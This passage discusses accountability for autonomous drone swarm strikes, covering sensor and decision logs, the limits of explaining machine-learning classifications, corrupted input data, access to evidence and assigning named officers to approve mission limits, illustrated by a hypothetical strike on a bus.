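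Britain has argued that automatic recording might improve accountability, and that there should be an auditable record of who decided to use a system and how they assessed it. This record of human decisions is as important as the sensor log, because a perfect account of how the drone classified a target would not show whether the commander had read the test results.

Machine learning limits what the sensor log can explain. Investigators may have the image the software received and the label it assigned, but be unable to tell why it chose that label. Running the software again on similar images could reveal that it tends to misidentify certain buses, but it wouldn't show what a person knew at the time.

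Logs can also accurately record false information. Oktenli warns that an enemy could slowly corrupt the swarm's picture of its surroundings while the swarm's records remained consistent. He therefore wants armed forces to check separately that incoming data has not been corrupted. In the bus case, investigators might compare the drone's recorded position with mobile phone footage from the street.

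Evidence may also be hard to obtain, because the state that launched the swarm usually holds it and may refuse to share it. Boulanin and colleagues argue that a weapon can be used lawfully only if its effects can be foreseen, limited and traced back to people. A state that builds a swarm without usable records would probably struggle to meet the last condition.

Records should be kept for routine administrative investigations as well as prosecutions. Bo and colleagues recommend such investigations, which can examine failures that fall short of war crimes. An investigation could find that the designer tested the swarm on too few buses, the manual was vague and the operator had no picture. Correcting all three problems might save more lives than trying to prove that one person had criminal intent.

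### Naming a person for each set of limits

An armed force could require a named person to approve every set of mission limits. Bo and colleagues recommend a broader scheme that sets out who is responsible for doing what, where and when. For the bus strike, the scheme would identify who approved the district, the half hour, the 90% threshold and the limit of six strikes.

The name would be most useful if the record also listed what that person had seen: the software version, its error rate in similar streets, the expected traffic and any restrictions from the legal review. The person would then find it hard to claim later that they hadn't known about buses. Anyone who changed the threshold would have to add their own name.

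However, a signature does not prove intent or recklessness. A commander who had no reason to doubt faulty test results would not be guilty merely because they signed. An armed force might also choose a junior officer to sign for a system that the officer did not understand and could not refuse to use. To prevent that, the person who signs would need the power to reject the mission and enough time to examine the limits.

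Naming one person as responsible for an unlawful strike should not hide the part others played. The commander may be responsible for sending the swarm into a busy district, the designer for omitting the camera image, and the reviewer for failing to notice the omission. A single signature on the mission limits would make the commander's decision easy to find, but investigators would still need the design and review records to find the designer's and reviewer's mistakes.
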